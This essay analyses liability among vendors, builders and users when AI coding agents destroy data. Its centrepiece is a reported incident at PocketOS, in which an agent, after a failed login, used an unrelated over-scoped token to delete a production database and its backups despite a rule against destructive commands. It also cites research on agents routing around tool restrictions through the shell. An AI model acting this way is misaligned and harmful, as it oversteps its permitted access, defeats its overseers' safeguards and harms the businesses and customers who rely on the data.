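PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when a login failed. The agent looked for another way in, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Jer Crane, the founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the volume held the live database and its backups, and that deleting it took nine seconds.

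PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway replies that it offers narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or project. It concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. The two accounts are compatible, and together they describe a loose default. PocketOS formally chose the token's scope, much as a builder who pastes a line from a tutorial chooses what the line does.

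Railway's other default was easier to fix. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion made by a program through Railway's API could not be undone. Another customer had lost a volume this way 11 days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway kept the default after that complaint but changed it within days of Crane's widely read post. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay on 1 May.

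Crane blamed Railway and Cursor, whose agent had broken a written rule against destructive commands. The rule could not stop the agent because it was only an instruction in a prompt. Crane doesn't say which approval mode PocketOS used. A few weeks later, Plaskett found that Cursor's editor on macOS asked for approval by default before contacting an address that wasn't on its allowlist. If PocketOS had that default and Railway's address was not on the list, somebody should have been asked to approve the connection. If PocketOS had switched to a looser mode, it is partly at fault.

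The rental firms had made none of these choices. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, but the firms had already done some of that work by hand. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The firms were in a similar position to the websites that Mirai knocked offline with other people's cameras.

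### How often the data comes back

All three companies got their systems or data back, but many users do not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. Where a report made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40 percent of users could not recover everything, and 23 percent lost all the affected data. Another 29 percent recovered with substantial effort.

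People are more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower than the reported share. Whether a backup exists affects L more than anything the agent does. A builder who keeps a copy elsewhere, as the UT Austin instructor with the loose settings did, limits the loss before changing any defaults.

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the reports by whether the model, the harness (the software that runs the model's tool calls, which an SDK supplies) or the user had contributed to the problem. Many reports had more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports and the harness in 218. In 77 reports, the agent got around a rule on one of its built-in tools by using the shell.

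These counts make it difficult to blame accidents on builders who loosen settings. In three quarters of the reports, the harness had failed in some way, and in many of them the protection was on and did not work. The counts depend partly on judgment, because an agent labelled most of the reports using definitions the researchers had developed by hand. Zhong and colleagues also describe how vendors push users towards overrides. When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, some products offer to run it again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, people turn the sandbox off. These users have loosened the default in response to an offer the vendor designed.

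### Contracts and the warning on the flag

A builder who suffers a loss would first look at its contract with the vendor. OpenAI, Anthropic and large cloud providers such as AWS sell to businesses on standard terms. These terms generally limit how much the vendor will pay if something goes wrong, usually based on what the customer has paid, and make the customer responsible for how it uses the service.

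Cloud and AI contracts differ mostly in what they leave to the customer. A cloud provider takes care of the machines and leaves the customer to configure accounts, roles and networks, while an AI company leaves the customer to check the model's output before relying on it. A customer can check text by reading it, but an agent's output includes commands that the SDK may run within a second, so a builder can check those only through the permission settings. A builder who turns those settings off gives up the main way to meet their side of the contract.

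The limit on a vendor's liability matters more than the contract's wording about responsibility. If a builder pays $1,000 a month and the vendor's liability is limited to one year's fees, the builder can recover at most $12,000 of a $200,000 loss, or 6 percent, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. Large companies can negotiate a higher limit, unlike developers who accept the terms online.

A builder who starts an agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or accepts the warning that comes with it has probably weakened any claim against the vendor. The vendor can show that the builder knew about the risk and that the product did what the documentation described. The vendor would have weaker evidence against a builder who wrote a broad rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which carries no such warning.

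The limits in the vendor's contract do not apply to a claim by a customer whose records the agent deletes. The customer will usually sue the builder, the company it knows, as the people in the Snowflake cases also sued the retailers. When it then pays and tries to recover the money from the vendor, the warning and the contract's limit on payment both count against the builder.

The user may not be the person who accepted the looser default. In an application built with an SDK, the builder writes the override into the code and the users never see a warning, so the vendor can show only that it warned the builder.

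### New rules in Europe and California

European law makes it harder for either party to pass the loss on. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software as well as devices, requires manufacturers to supply products with a secure default configuration and a way to return to it. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a product made specially for that customer. The Act's main duties have not yet taken effect.

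Under the Act, a builder that sells an agent under its own name is a manufacturer too. It has to ship its own product with secure defaults, and would not meet that duty just because the SDK was secure before the builder changed it. A company that builds an agent only for its own staff sells no product, so the Act does not put the same duty on it, even though the agent may hold just as much of other people's data. The Act also leaves out free software that nobody supplies commercially, including many of the small servers that connect agents to tools.

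It is unclear how a regulator would apply "secure by default" to an agent. An SDK that refuses unapproved calls seems to meet the requirement. Claude Code's auto mode is harder to judge, because the result may depend on whether the regulator compares it with the older approval prompts or with a sandbox.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person who suffers damage from a defective program can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive protects individuals and covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. It would not have helped PocketOS or the rental firms, which lost business records, but it might help someone if an agent deleted their family photographs.

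Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. The main uncertainty for builders is whether changing a setting counts as a substantial modification. Roughly, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a risk that the manufacturer did not foresee in its own assessment. A vendor that documents a bypass flag and gives it an alarming name has plainly foreseen its use. The vendor could therefore find it hard to argue that the builder had made a new product, so the warning that helps it against the builder under the contract might hurt it here.

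The vendor could still argue that the product wasn't defective, since a reasonable person does not expect protection after turning it off. That argument seems strong against a user who personally turned it off, but it is weaker against somebody who never knew about the setting. Courts have had little chance to decide these questions, because the directive applies only to products that reach the market after the new rules begin.

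The directive also holds manufacturers responsible for defects caused by updates they control. This could apply to a vendor that loosens a default in an update, as Anthropic did with pushes to a project's main branch, if the change leads to damage.

California's AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the vendor, the builder and the user. In a Californian lawsuit over a deletion like the one at PocketOS, none of them could use the defense that the agent had decided on its own to delete the database.

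AB 316 creates no new right to compensation, and vendors keep their other defences, such as arguing that they could not have foreseen the harm or that the builder was more to blame. The law would barely affect Amazon's explanation for the Kiro outage, because Amazon blames a person's access settings and denies that the AI was the cause. AB 316 may therefore encourage companies to argue about who changed which setting, and the courts have yet to show how they will settle such arguments.

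### Builder or vendor

The best argument for making the builder pay is that only the builder knows what the agent is for. Railway could not tell from a token that a volume held three months of car bookings. Anthropic cannot tell whether an agent in bypass mode is running shell commands in a disposable container, where the mode is harmless, or next to a hospital's records, where it is reckless. If vendors had to pay for the damage, they would probably remove the setting or charge every builder for the risks that a few take. Builders would also have less reason to keep backups.

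Vendors control thousands of deployments at once and see accidents that each builder sees only rarely. Railway's delay on API deletions protected all of its customers in one change. Without it, every customer would have had to learn that these deletions were permanent, find each token on its developers' machines and check what it could do. At two hours each, 10,000 customers would spend 20,000 hours on this, and some would still miss a token. A vendor that pays nothing when its default causes harm has little reason to make such a change before an accident becomes public.

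Both arguments are right about different settings. The vendor should usually bear the loss from a default that nobody changed, such as Replit's shared database, because the builder may not have known there was a choice. A builder who reads a specific warning, turns off a protection that worked and runs the agent on other people's data should bear most of the loss that follows. The hard cases are those where the builder made the change but the vendor had made it the easiest way to continue. Examples are the PocketOS token and a sandbox that users turn off after the product has repeatedly offered to work around it. Splitting those losses gives each side a reason to prevent them, but each still bears only part of the loss, which is what led the builder in the opening example to loosen the restriction.

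An injured third party should not have to win that argument before being paid. The law could let them claim the full amount from either company and leave the two companies to divide it, as it often does when several people cause one injury. This also deals with the builder that has only $40,000, because the vendor would cover the rest. But vendors would then carry some of the risk from their poorest customers, and might charge them more or refuse to sell to them.

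Dividing the loss fairly also requires knowing what the settings were. Outsiders cannot check Amazon's account of the Kiro outage, and Crane's post leaves out the approval mode. An SDK could record each session's permission mode, who set it, and whether it came from the vendor's default, a settings file or a line in the builder's code. This would add no friction for the builder, so F would not rise, and the record would show whose choice had let the agent act.
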